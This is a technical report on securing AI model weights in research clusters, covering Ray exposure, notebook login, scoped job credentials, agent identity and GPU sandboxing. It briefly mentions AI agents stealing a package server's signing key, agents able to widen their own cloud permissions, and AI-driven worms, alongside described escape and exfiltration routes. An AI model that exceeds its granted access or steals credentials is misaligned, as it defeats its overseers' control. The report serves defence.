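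An attacker can also get in through a researcher's browser. A flaw in versions of Ray before 2.52.0 let a malicious web page run commands through a copy of Ray on the visitor's own laptop. In August 2026, CISA listed the flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Anyscale had released the fix nine months earlier. Saglam advised teams to look for old versions in "long-lived notebook environments", among other places, and these may keep running old software if nobody restarts them.

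### A viewer with a root shell

Google's managed version of Ray had a related weakness that didn't require exposure to the internet. Shparaga and Hasson, the XM Cyber researchers who took the Custom Code Service Agent's credentials from a Ray cluster, started with Vertex AI Viewer, a standard read-only role. They found that Google's web console showed users with this role a link labelled "Head node interactive shell", which opened a root shell on the cluster's main machine. From that shell, users could fetch the service agent's token.

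They needed only two permissions, to list and view the project's "persistent resources", which include Ray clusters. With the token, a person whose role allowed only viewing could change the project's data. An administrator who checked which employees could submit jobs would have missed everyone who could gain access this way. The attack works only if a Ray cluster is already running. Shparaga and Hasson recommend giving the two permissions only to people who need to use the machines.

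### Who is responsible for a safe default

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was working as intended, and they report no fuller explanation. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale explained in more detail why Ray's dashboard has no login. It argued that Ray exists to run the code people send it, so someone who can reach the dashboard already has the right to run code and gains nothing from the missing login. Customers therefore have to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would create a "facade of security" that users would rely on too much.

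Oligo Security found ready-made Ray deployment files that could expose the dashboard to the internet by default. The industry experts it consulted didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs. Because Anyscale disputed that the dashboard's lack of a login was a flaw, many security scanners didn't report it.

The public catalogue of software flaws still marks Ray's missing login as disputed, according to the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*. In November 2025, the security company VulnCheck added an entry for Ray's login being off by default and rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity in *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. The catalogue's administrators rejected the new entry because the default was not a flaw under the vendor's own security model and because the entry conflicted with the earlier record, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*.

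Anyscale recommends isolating the network, as do the researchers, including Bishop Fox, one of the security companies that reported the missing login. The two sides disagree about customers who don't follow this advice, but Anyscale has moved towards the researchers' position. In November 2025 it announced an optional login token, which *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) called "a missing layer". According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turned the token on by default for clusters on a user's own machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters.

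Anyscale's worry about false security is still partly justified. Everyone who uses a Ray cluster shares one token, so a team can keep strangers out but can't give colleagues different permissions. The token also doesn't expire. To remove one person's access, the team has to restart the cluster with a new token and give that token to everyone else.

### How Isambard controls access to notebooks

The University of Bristol gives each person separate access to the two national supercomputers it runs, Isambard-AI and Isambard 3. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which their team built in less than six months.

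Access begins with a project, which has an end date. Staff invite a principal investigator, who can then invite researchers. Most researchers log in through their own university (federated login) and lose access if they leave. Someone with a valid university login but no invitation can't complete registration. People from organizations outside the federation, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, use a separate login service that the Isambard team manages.

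Each researcher gets a separate Linux account for every project, whereas Slurm usually uses one account per person. Separate accounts make it possible to prevent work on one project from accessing another project's files, even when the same person works on both.

To open a notebook, a researcher visits its web address, and the system then takes these steps:

1. A central service called the identity broker confirms who the researcher is.
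2. The broker asks the project portal whether this person may use notebooks.
3. If so, the broker issues a token that works for a limited time.
4. A program on the cluster checks the token with the broker.
5. Only then does the cluster start a notebook on one of its computing machines.

Researchers who prefer a command line go through similar checks and receive a short-lived certificate for SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. They connect through a locked-down intermediate machine because the cluster's login machines aren't directly reachable from the internet.

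The design also provides several ways to withdraw access. A principal investigator can remove a researcher, and everyone on a project loses access when it ends. In an emergency, people outside the Isambard team can cut off one user's connection or close the whole SSH service. This is useful even with short-lived SSH certificates, because an expired certificate normally blocks new logins but doesn't close open connections.

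The notebook route worked for 45 trainees at once during a workshop in September 2024. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that the separate network zones can confuse people and will be harder to manage as the service grows. Encryption of the fast internal network and shared file systems was also incomplete. They assessed their own design, and an independent security assessment was still to come. The token check controls who may start a notebook, but code running in the notebook can still use everything the account can reach.

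### Comparing the controls

Developers can reduce that remaining access in several ways.

| Control | What it reduces | What it leaves | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle timeout | The hours for which a forgotten session stays open | Full access while the session is active | They lose variables held in memory |
| Separate identities for exploration and training | The files and services that a notebook can reach | Shared code that training jobs may load later | They have to move work between two environments |
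| No frontier weights in interactive sessions | Direct copying of the most valuable models | Other secrets, and any jobs the session can submit | They can't examine those weights live |
| Time-limited elevation, meaning extra permissions that expire | The hours for which the extra permissions exist | Theft during those hours | They have to ask and perhaps wait |

Suppose a researcher keeps a notebook open for two weeks (336 hours), works in it for eight hours on each of ten days, and needs frontier weights for three hours in total. With permanent permission, the notebook can access the weights for all 336 hours. Closing the session after an hour without activity reduces that to about 90 hours. Granting access temporarily instead, in two periods of two hours each, reduces it to four hours.

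An intruder who briefly gets into the notebook at a random moment would have about a 1% chance of arriving during a grant, but one who stays can wait for the next grant. Elevation therefore protects better if it opens a fresh session, with none of the packages or processes from the old one.

Idle timeouts are easy to add but weak against a deliberate attack. The attacker on Sysdig's honeypot needed less than three minutes. It is also hard to define activity. A timer that counts only keystrokes as activity would stop an experiment running overnight, while one that also counts running code would let a malicious program keep the session open.

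Separate identities can fail if the notebook can submit training jobs, because an intruder who can't read the weights from the notebook might submit a job that can. The developer would have to require a new login or a colleague's approval for jobs that can read the weights, or let the notebook submit only jobs with the same limited access as its own. Of these controls, keeping frontier weights out of interactive sessions protects the most valuable files most directly, provided that the developer also restricts job submission in one of these ways.

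### Debugging a large job while it runs

Researchers can reasonably object that some debugging requires live access. A training run on thousands of GPUs may stop responding after several days because of one faulty machine or a timing error that never appears in a smaller test. The evidence may exist only in the running processes' memory, so restarting the job would destroy it. Meanwhile, the GPUs sit idle at great expense. An engineer with a shell can examine the processes immediately.

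Nobody seems to have published figures on how often this happens or how much time a shell saves. The closest evidence is about convenience in general. Thomas and colleagues found that when users had to do extra work to secure a notebook, they would "do the easy insecure thing they've always done". If a developer bans shells without offering a good alternative, engineers may build their own shells with weaker protection.

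The San Diego centre responded by making the safer method easier. One command submits the notebook as a batch job and returns an encrypted web link, which expires no later than the cluster's time limit for jobs. More than 60 people used this system at a summer school in 2020. Thomas and colleagues report that users generally find it easy, though they don't measure how many stopped using the insecure method.

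For large training jobs, a developer could provide a tool that lets engineers see which function each process is executing but not run other commands. This would help locate many stalled processes but might not explain why a model's calculations had gone wrong. Engineers could also reproduce a fault in a model of the same size with random weights. That should work for many communication and memory errors, though not for a fault that depends on what the model has learned.

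Some cases will still need a shell in the real job. A second person can approve it for an hour, and the system can record the commands. Removing the job's permission to read the checkpoint won't protect weights already loaded into memory, so limits on outgoing data matter more at that point. If the shell's connection is the only way to send data out and carries at most one megabyte per second, copying the two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 23 days.

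## Giving each job its own identity and short-lived credentials

When a batch job's configuration lists the files it needs, a platform can use that list to issue the job a scoped credential, which works only for named resources and actions, and only for a set time. The job then doesn't need the standing permissions of a shared service account.

### From declaration to expiry

Suppose a researcher wants to test one checkpoint on a set of programming tasks. The job would go through these steps:

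1. The researcher's configuration declares what the job will read (the checkpoint and the tasks) and where it will write (one results folder).
2. The platform checks whether the researcher may use those files and whether company policy lets evaluation jobs use them. If either answer is no, it rejects the job.
3. The scheduler chooses machines, and the job starts there without any storage credential.
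4. The platform confirms which job is running on those machines, which is called attestation, and gives the job a document that proves its identity.
5. The job sends this proof to an issuer, a service that returns a token. The token specifies the files, what the job may do with them, which storage system should accept the token (its audience) and when it expires.
6. The storage system checks the token and records both the job and the researcher beside each request.
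7. When the job ends, the issuer stops renewing the token, and any remaining copy expires soon afterwards.

Checking the declaration before the job starts also avoids some late failures. The user on Google's forum whose upload failed after fine-tuning would have learned about the missing permission before using any GPU time.

### The intersection rule

The second step can be written as a formula. Let U be the set of permissions that the submitter has, D the set that the job declares, and P the set that policy allows for that class of job. Each permission pairs an action with a resource, such as reading checkpoint A. The job's rights, R, are the permissions that appear in all three sets:

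R = U ∩ D ∩ P

Suppose the researcher may read checkpoints A and B and the frontier weights. They submit an evaluation that declares A and the frontier weights, but policy lets evaluations read only A and B. The intersection contains only A, so the platform should reject the job and explain why. If it started the job with access only to A, the job would fail when it tried to open the frontier weights.

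Without U, a new employee could declare a checkpoint they have no right to read and let the job fetch it, as in the earlier example of a shared evaluation service. Without D, a senior researcher's plotting script would get all of the researcher's access. If a researcher has wide access and declares too much, P can still keep frontier weights out of any class of job that runs strangers' code.

The formula gives the job's actual access only if the job has no other credentials. If the machine's credentials allow a set M, and keys that the code finds in files or environment variables allow a set K, the code can use R ∪ M ∪ K. A single old storage key can therefore give the job access that R was meant to exclude. To keep M and K small, a platform has to block the job from the cloud metadata service and avoid giving it tokens it doesn't need. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha,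 2026), a security framework for AI agents on Kubernetes, recommends never using the default service account and turns off Kubernetes' automatic token for every pod that doesn't call the central server.

### How a platform confirms which job is running

A program can't prove its identity with a password unless somebody has already given it one, and then the password needs protection. Attestation avoids this problem by identifying the program from facts that the machine, the operating system and the scheduler can supply about it. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming software and proving its identity in this way, and SPIRE is a program that implements it.

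A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, such as "spiffe://lab.example/evaluations/job-1842" for a research job. The job proves its identity with either a certificate and private key or a signed token. Certificates are safer where the software supports them, because someone who intercepts a token can reuse it, as Vega explains in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (2020).

SPIRE checks the machine first. A helper program on each machine (called an agent, though it involves no AI) gets an identity document from the cloud provider and sends it to a central server, which checks it with the provider. On a company's own hardware, a key in a security chip can identify the machine instead, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*.

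The job then requests its identity from the helper over a local connection, without presenting a credential. The helper gets the identity of the requesting process from the operating system, and can look up the process's service account and namespace in Kubernetes. It checks these details against a registration entry, which lists the conditions for receiving a particular identity. In an example from Vega, a payments service gets its identity only if it runs on the right group of machines, in the right namespace, under the right service account and from a particular container image.

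A job has its own identity only if its registration entry includes a condition that no other job meets, such as running under a service account created for that job. Encryption Consulting, a security company, warns that without narrow conditions, any workload on a machine can claim any identity registered for that machine.

The timing of registration also affects how many identities an intruder can claim. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, the server sends each helper only the entries its machine is entitled to use. If the platform registers every job for the whole cluster so that jobs can start anywhere, an intruder who takes over one machine could claim every job's identity. Waiting until the scheduler has chosen the machines limits the intruder to the identities of jobs placed on that machine.

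Attestation doesn't show what a program will do. A check on the container image covers the files in the image, but any package the job installs after starting, or pickle file it loads, runs under the same identity. SPIFFE and SPIRE also don't decide what an identity may access, and Vega lists this as outside the projects' scope. A company could give 4,000 jobs separate identities but let them all use the same cloud role, one that can read the weights. Its logs would improve, but every job could still read the weights.

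### Exchanging the proof for a narrower token

The issuer's work in the fifth step also has a standard, OAuth Token Exchange (January 2020), which lets a program exchange one token for another with different limits. According to Darinor's blog post *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), the new token can name both the person who delegated the authority, in its "sub" field, and whoever is using it, in its "act" field. For a research job, these would be the researcher and the job. If a storage log records both names, an investigator doesn't have to match a shared account's requests with separate job records.

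A job that uses storage on a commercial cloud also needs a credential the cloud accepts. Both AWS and Google can issue one that is narrower than the role behind it. On AWS, a program that requests temporary credentials for a role can attach a session policy, and the credentials allow only what both the role and the policy allow. If the role can read 40 checkpoint folders, for example, the program can request a credential that reads only one. Google's version, called a Credential Access Boundary, restricts a token to chosen parts of Cloud Storage. Neither mechanism can add permissions that the original identity lacks. With either one, a platform can limit each job's access without creating a new role for each of thousands of jobs.

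The issuer has to narrow the role's permissions outside the job. If the job receives the full role and its code is supposed to request a narrower credential, malicious code can skip that request. The issuer should therefore keep the full role and give the job only the narrower credential.

Podala Narasimha argues that the team that runs the platform should control which Kubernetes service account corresponds to which cloud role. Otherwise, an AI agent that can edit its own namespace might widen its cloud permissions by changing a line in its service account's settings.

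### Illustration: 4,000 jobs a day

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cluster runs 4,000 jobs a day, each lasting three hours, and that 200 of them need frontier weights. At first, all the jobs share a role that can read the weights, and each job gets a credential that works for 24 hours. The developer then switches to scoped credentials, so only the 200 jobs that need the weights can read them, using one-hour tokens that the platform renews while each job runs. The last token may outlive the job by up to an hour, so each job's tokens work for at most four hours in total.

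| Arrangement | Jobs a day that can read the weights | Hours each job's credentials work | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared role, 24-hour credentials | 4,000 | 24 | 96,000 |
| Shared role, one-hour tokens with renewal | 4,000 | 4 | 16,000 |
| Scoped credentials that last 24 hours | 200 | 24 | 4,800 |
| Scoped one-hour tokens with renewal | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Scoped one-hour tokens without renewal | 200 | 1 | 200 |

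The switch reduces the total by a factor of 120. Fewer jobs account for a factor of 20 and shorter lifetimes for a factor of 6. The last row would suit a job that reads the weights file only once, at the start.

How much this helps depends on the attack. If an intruder steals the account of a researcher who has no right to the weights, the intruder's jobs can read them under the shared role but not under scoped credentials. A malicious package is harder to contain because it can run in many jobs, and the attacker needs only one that can read the weights. If the package runs in ten jobs chosen at random, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has that access. If it runs in 400 jobs, about 20 probably do.

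As with the token in the log, shorter lifetimes help mainly when someone finds a credential later, and do little against code that starts copying immediately.

### Whether an AI agent should act as its user

AI agents complicate the rule because they can start jobs that no person has individually requested. Under all the designs below, an agent working for somebody shouldn't have more access than that person, but the designs differ on whether it should have all of that person's access.

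PegasusAI Studio, a web platform where AI agents build and run scientific computations, gives the agent the same access as its user (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, *Pegasus AI Studio*, 2026). A researcher logs in through their own institution, and the platform starts a private container with a fresh token for the job scheduler. The agent runs in that container with the researcher's token and under the researcher's account, rather than a service account.

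Approval rules limit what the agent does with this access. By default, it can edit the researcher's project files freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, where it might change its own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a set of jobs, even if the researcher has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Thareja and colleagues tested the platform on real research. In one case, two runs failed while an agent was rebuilding the image processing behind the pictures of the black hole M87. With the researcher's approval, the agent repaired the software and completed all 55 jobs under the researcher's identity. A version for university clusters has run with three test users on a three-machine cluster, but not yet at a production site. These tests show that the scheduler received the right identity, but they were case studies of ordinary work and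 give little evidence about how the system would withstand an attack.

Other keys can also return to a Studio job. The scheduler starts each job in a clean environment, so the job doesn't inherit a key for an outside service that the researcher has set in a session. The standard fix for Studio's agents is to read the key when generating the computation and put it in the job's environment. The scheduler token may be well controlled, but that key belongs to K in the earlier formula and may last much longer than the token.

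Podala Narasimha proposes giving each agent its own identity. When an agent works for a person, a gateway exchanges the person's token for a narrower one that names both the person and the agent, and each tool allows only actions that both are permitted to take. An agent that restarts failed programs then could not read passwords, even if the engineer it works for can.

A separate identity also lets Kubernetes apply some rules only to agents. One of Podala Narasimha's rules prevents agents from deleting programs or shutting them down completely. The central server enforces this rule, so it still applies if someone steals an agent's token and bypasses the gateway. If agents used their engineers' identities, the server couldn't distinguish the agents' requests from the engineers' own.

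The framework has a gap here because it also lets agents use impersonation, a Kubernetes feature that makes the server evaluate a request as if the human had sent it. A rule that looks for agents' account names won't match such a request, so an administrator who wants both features would have to write the rule differently. Problems like this are easy to miss without testing, and Podala Narasimha evaluates the framework only by working through four imagined attacks and reports no measurements.

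*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company manages its coding agent, Codex. Employees have to log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, and Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store. The company can log employees' prompts, their approvals and the results of the agent's commands. These measures connect the agent's activity to a company account, but what the agent can access still depends partly on the employee's permissions. For example, one published rule lets Codex use Kubernetes' "get" command without approval. As written, the rule would also cover a request for stored secrets, which would succeed if the employee's account is allowed to read them.

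OpenAI published this account on May 8, 2026, four days before an agent left the first note on the shared package server. The measures covered coding agents that employees used at work, not research workloads.

The other setting is persistent agents, which keep running between tasks. OpenAI runs them with a combination of measures that includes agent identity, sandboxing and automatic review. It also started developing OpenClaw Enterprise, open-source software for managing such agents, which it and the software company Red Hat are now piloting. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) announces fine-grained permissions and hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted workloads. Lin also mentions that OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with "full access to codebases and plugins". An OpenAI employee praises one that can find the cause of a problem, write a fix and merge it. The agent is clearly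 useful partly because it has broad access. Lin reports no test results, and the software had not reached version 1.0 in September 2026, so we have little basis yet for judging how well its permissions contain an agent.

The best argument for letting an agent act as its user is simplicity. Thareja and colleagues point out that a computing centre can judge the agent's jobs by the rules it already applies to people's jobs. Giving the agent only its own identity can be worse if nothing checks the user's rights. Someone with little access could then use the agent as a confused deputy, asking it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

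Darinor objects that when an agent uses a person's token, every log attributes the agent's actions to that person. If a web page tricks the agent into exporting a customer list, the logs show an employee running a legitimate export. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommended that agents use delegated authority instead of impersonating users. Studio partly answers this objection because it always records how much each researcher's agent is used. But it keeps the text of prompts and commands only if the researcher agrees. Without that consent, an investigator might know that the agent was active but not what it ran.

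Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, takes a middle position and chooses whose authority to use for each tool. The agent runs one query with the employee's authority but uses its own identity for BigQuery. A separate system sends emails after someone approves them.

For an AI developer, giving agents narrower rights than their users have seems the better choice. Some people who use agents for research may be able to read frontier weights, and an agent acting as one of them would have that access for every task. A typical user of a university platform can reach much less, so the extra setup brings less benefit there. Some agents also have no user to act as. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an automatic alert starts the agent, and an engineer becomes involved only when the agent asks for approval to restart a program.

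The standards are less settled than the principle. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the problem of identifying AI agents came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The OpenID Foundation (2026) names unclear identity as a risk when an agent starts further agents. Under the intersection rule, a new agent should presumably get at most the rights of the agent that started it. To enforce this, a storage system would need proof of the whole chain of agents, and Darinor describes that chain as something "nobody enforces yet".

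### Runs that outlast their tokens

SPIRE's identity documents last one hour by default, and the helper program supplies a new one before the old one expires. A 60-day training run would need 1,440 hourly renewals. If the issuer of its storage tokens fails for long enough, the run can't save its next checkpoint and may lose expensive work. Renewing each token halfway through its life leaves half an hour to fix the issuer before the token expires. The platform could also give the run a longer-lived token that can only add new files to its own folder, and keep short lifetimes for tokens that can read weights.

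Renewal also helps an intruder who is already inside the job. The job can request its identity from the helper without a password, so malicious code running in the job can too. That code can keep getting new tokens until the job stops.

A developer has to decide whether the issuer checks the submitter's rights again at each renewal. If it does, a dismissed employee's jobs lose access within an hour, even if one of them is a two-month training run. The developer could let a colleague take over responsibility for such a run before the next renewal.

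Token requests can also disrupt very large jobs. Suppose a run has 10,000 processes on 1,250 machines, and each process requests its own storage token every hour. If one request in 10,000 fails, the run will average one failure an hour. When the processes train in step, one stalled process can hold up the rest. The processes would also send their first requests at almost the same moment.

SPIRE's design reduces this load for identity documents, because the helper on each machine caches them and checks local processes without involving the server. A platform could handle storage tokens the same way, with one token per machine, which would cut the requests from 10,000 to 1,250 an hour. The platform could also spread those requests out. Logs would then show which machine read a file but not which process. That is enough detail if each machine runs only one job at a time.

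### Declarations that ask for too much

A researcher who has lost a run because of a missing permission has good reason to declare every folder the next run might need. Colleagues then copy the configuration. In the illustration, if 1,000 jobs declared the frontier weights and policy allowed it, the total with one-hour tokens would rise from 800 hours to 4,000. The platform could compare each declaration with the files the job opened and suggest a shorter list for next time.

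A developer could also require a colleague's approval for any job that reads frontier weights. At two minutes each, 200 approvals a day would take almost seven hours, and people who approve that many requests may stop reading them. Podala Narasimha lists approval fatigue among the risks that remain in the framework. The framework ties each approval to one exact action, so it can't be used for anything else, and sets an expiry time. For research jobs, one approval could cover a week of runs with the same code and the same declaration, which would save time without letting someone substitute a different program.

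An exploratory script that chooses its next checkpoint while running could request more access from the issuer at that point, and the platform would apply the intersection rule again. The job might then have to wait for a person to approve the request, leaving its GPUs idle.

### A compromised issuer

In SPIRE, only the central server holds the keys that sign identities, according to Vega. An intruder on an ordinary machine can't create new identities, but one who takes the server's keys can create an identity for any job in its trust domain, the group of systems that rely on the same root keys. Short lifetimes don't help in that case, as OpenAI found when agents stole its package server's signing key. Even without the keys, anyone who can add registration entries can give their own job somebody else's identity.

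Vega recommends separate trust domains for environments with different security practices. A developer could use one server for ordinary research and another, with fewer administrators and stricter registration rules, for the 200 jobs that need frontier weights. If it also gives each server its own issuer of storage tokens, the issuer for ordinary jobs never needs a role that can read those weights, so an attacker who controls that issuer can't grant access to them. The developer then has to maintain two systems and keep both available for jobs to run.

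### Jobs that are allowed to read the weights

A malicious package in one of the 200 jobs can use that job's identity and unexpired token. Because the researcher has declared the weights as an input, the storage system would allow the package to read them. An unusual second read of the checkpoint might raise an alarm, but the package can avoid this by waiting for the legitimate code to load the weights and then copying them from memory.

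Anyone who copies the weights still has to get them out of the cluster. Podala Narasimha notes that Google's VPC Service Controls, for example, can limit where data goes even when the credentials are valid. A developer can also reduce the number of jobs that read the weights, since many of the 200 jobs may need only the model's answers.

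## Sandboxes for untrusted code on GPU machines

Scoping a job's credentials limits what the job can do with them, but it doesn't stop the job's code from stealing credentials that belong to the machine or to another job. Suppose an evaluation shares an eight-GPU machine with a job that has loaded frontier weights, and the evaluation installs a malicious package. The evaluation's token can't read the weights, but if the package takes over the machine's kernel, it can steal the other job's token or copy the weights from memory.

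A working sandbox confines the package to the evaluation, so the job can't use the machine's permissions (M in the earlier formula) or those of neighbouring jobs. The package can still use the evaluation's own permissions (R), so a developer also needs narrow credentials.

### Why GPUs are harder to isolate

A program controls a GPU through a driver, part of which runs in the kernel with full control of the machine. The driver has to process complicated commands from code that may be malicious, and a mistake in handling them could give that code the same control. NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs in AI clusters. Edera, which sells isolation software, writes in *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* that NVIDIA's driver adds four modules to the kernel of every machine in a cluster, even those that never run a GPU job, though this presumably depends on how administrators install the driver. Edera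 also complains that the code is closed, but NVIDIA has published source code for its kernel modules since 2022.

A GPU can also read and write the machine's main memory without involving the processor, a feature called direct memory access (DMA). This speeds up training, but the processor's usual protections between programs don't apply to this kind of access. Separate hardware, the IOMMU, limits which parts of memory each device can reach. If an administrator misconfigures the IOMMU, code that controls a GPU might be able to read memory belonging to other programs.

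Large training runs use many machines, which exchange data over a fast network. To avoid delays, the network cards can copy data straight into another machine's memory, bypassing both machines' kernels. Firewall rules enforced in the kernel don't apply to this traffic. An administrator who blocks a job's ordinary connections therefore also has to divide the fast network, for example by partitioning it at the switches. Otherwise the job may still be able to contact machines that run other people's jobs.

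These machines usually share a file system too, so every part of a run can read the same data and checkpoints. Many shared file systems accept whatever user ID the machine reports. Code that escapes its sandbox and takes over a machine could report somebody else's ID and read that person's files, including files that no job on that machine had opened.

### What each kind of sandbox still shares

An ordinary container shares its kernel and GPU driver with every other container on the machine, so a flaw in either may let code escape. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek adds a second boundary by running its containers inside virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Code that takes over one of these kernels controls that virtual machine and its containers, but not the physical machine.

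gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. The substitute runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's requests itself, so malicious code has far fewer ways to reach a flaw in the real kernel. GPU commands are an exception, because gVisor relays them to the machine's own driver, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. An early design document, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), explicitly ruled out adding any isolation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and hardware provide.

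Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that gVisor doesn't protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's driver, though it still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel. It also tells customers not to let sandboxed containers take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them. Similarly, gVisor's *TPU Support* acknowledges that a sandboxed program using a TPU, Google's own AI chip, is less isolated from the machine's hardware than one using only the CPU.

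Sandboxes with separate kernels can also leak information through shared files. An operating system keeps recently read files in memory, in the page cache, and two sandboxes that read the same file may share one copy. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) investigates leaks through this cache between containers and between virtual machines, and notes that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of the machine's files. These leaks usually reveal which parts of a shared file another sandbox has read, not the contents of a private file. DeepSeek shares the cache on purpose to save memory, and in a test on a training workload this cut peak memory use by 40.2%. It shares only read-only system and tool files, which should limit what one sandbox can learn about another.

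A small virtual machine with its own GPU gives stronger protection because the job has its own kernel and its own copy of the driver. Malicious code that exploits a driver flaw gains control of only its own virtual machine. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs containers this way. The physical machine's driver releases the GPU, and the job then controls the hardware directly, an arrangement called passthrough. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental version that requires a GPU nothing else is using. The job still shares the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and depends on the IOMMU to limit which memory the GPU can access.

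*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which describes an experiment that confined AI-driven malware to virtual machines, treats GPU passthrough as weakening the boundary. Five of the 33 target machines had a GPU, each in a separate IOMMU group. The paper states that cloud providers avoid direct passthrough for untrusted workloads. This seems too broad, since large clouds rent out virtual machines with whole GPUs passed through. But with passthrough, a job controls a physical device that another job will use later, so the platform has to reset the GPU and clear its memory in between.

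Partitioning divides one GPU among several jobs. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each job its own share of the processors and memory. DeepSeek uses MIG to benchmark small GPU programs side by side, and lets programs share a GPU more loosely when their speed doesn't matter. Partitioning affects only the GPU, so each job still needs a container or virtual machine around it. A 2023 paper challenged MIG's isolation after working out how the GPU translates memory addresses. In October 2026, *PAGE404* reported breaking GPU isolation through page migration, in which hardware moves data between memories. Frontier models need many whole GPUs, so this research matters more for small experiments that share one.

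A confidential virtual machine protects a job from the machine it runs on. The processor encrypts the job's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it, and some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, extend the protection to their own memory. In the opening example, this would help the job with the frontier weights if the malicious package took over the physical machine, because that job's memory would be encrypted. But if the package were inside the confidential virtual machine, it could read the same data as the legitimate code and send it through any connection the job had.

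Confidential machines are also harder to set up. NVIDIA's guide to secure AI operations warns that they depend on particular combinations of hardware, driver and firmware. An older release of NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* supported only new installations, so a team couldn't convert an existing cluster, but it could mix confidential and ordinary machines in one cluster and keep the confidential ones for its most valuable jobs.

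| Sandbox | Kernel | GPU driver | GPU memory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Shared | Shared | Separated only by the driver and hardware | Whatever the machine's rules allow |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel for most requests | Shared | Separated only by the driver and hardware | Whatever the rules allow |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | Separate | Separate | The whole GPU, until the next job | Needs limits outside the virtual machine |
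| Partitioned GPU | Depends on the container or virtual machine | Depends on the container or virtual machine | Separate share, with some common hardware | No added protection |
| Confidential virtual machine with its own GPU | Separate, with encrypted memory | Separate | Protected from the host machine | No added protection against code inside |

### Flaws in NVIDIA's container software

The best-documented container escapes on GPU machines involved the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which prepares a container to use a GPU. Wiz, the company that scanned AI firms for leaked credentials, found a flaw (CVE-2024-0132) that let an attacker escape the container if they could get a cluster to run a malicious image. NVIDIA's September 2024 fix was incomplete, and a related flaw, CVE-2025-23359, needed another update in early 2025.

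In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* disclosed a third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which let a malicious container gain full administrator access to the machine. It scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needed few permissions and no action from a victim, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025), so a stolen researcher account might have been enough. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, which manages GPU software on Kubernetes. The US agency CISA rated the technical impact "total" but recorded no exploitation in its July 2025 assessment, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*.

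These flaws were in privileged software that sets up the container, not in the GPU or the researcher's program. That software runs before the program starts, so limits that take effect only once the program is running would have come too late. A small virtual machine can help if the toolkit runs inside it, because an attacker who exploits the toolkit then becomes administrator of the virtual machine only.

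The first and third flaws were disclosed almost ten months apart. A developer that installed every fix promptly would still have run vulnerable software for most of that time without knowing it.

### Training code that its operators may not inspect

Suppose a hospital wants a company to train a model on patient records without seeing them, and the company wants to keep its model and code secret, so the hospital can't check whether the code leaks records. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, designed a system called CITADEL++ for cases like this, assuming that the training code might be malicious.

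In CITADEL++'s threat model, no participant trusts another. The cloud provider may tamper with the machine's kernel, the company running the system may try to add a backdoor, and the owners of the model and some of the datasets may work together to learn other owners' data. The threat model assumes that the confidential hardware works as intended. It excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through effects such as how long a program takes to run.

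A training session works as follows:

1. The owners encrypt their data, model and code and upload them. They give the keys to a service that runs in its own confidential machine.
2. That service uses attestation to check that the training machines run the expected open-source CITADEL++ software. It then releases the keys to them and discards its own copies.
3. For each training step, the CITADEL++ software starts the secret code in a new process with few privileges. The process receives only the records for that step and a clean file system.
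4. The code calculates gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust the model's weights. It can send them only to the CITADEL++ software that started it.
5. That software limits the size of the gradients and adds a random mask. When the system combines the gradients from all the datasets, the masks add up to a small amount of noise, which hides any one person's record.

Starting a new process for each step stops the code from collecting records in a file or shared memory and sending them out later. The training machines also have no remote login, so their operators can't open a shell in a running job as they can on an ordinary cluster.

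A developer could use a similar structure to protect weights from research code, giving the code one output channel and checking the output outside the sandbox. The check would need to be different, because noise that hides one patient's record wouldn't necessarily hide a model's weights. A strict limit on output size would at least make copying the weights slow.

### What isolation costs in speed and capacity

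The performance overhead depends heavily on the workload. *MaLV-OS* (2025) compared training in virtual machines with GPU passthrough to training directly on the same hardware. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) tested HAMi and FCSP, two programs that let several jobs share a GPU through software. Chen and colleagues ran CITADEL++ with and without its sandbox.

| Source | What it added | Hardware | Workload | Result |
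|---|---|---|---|---|
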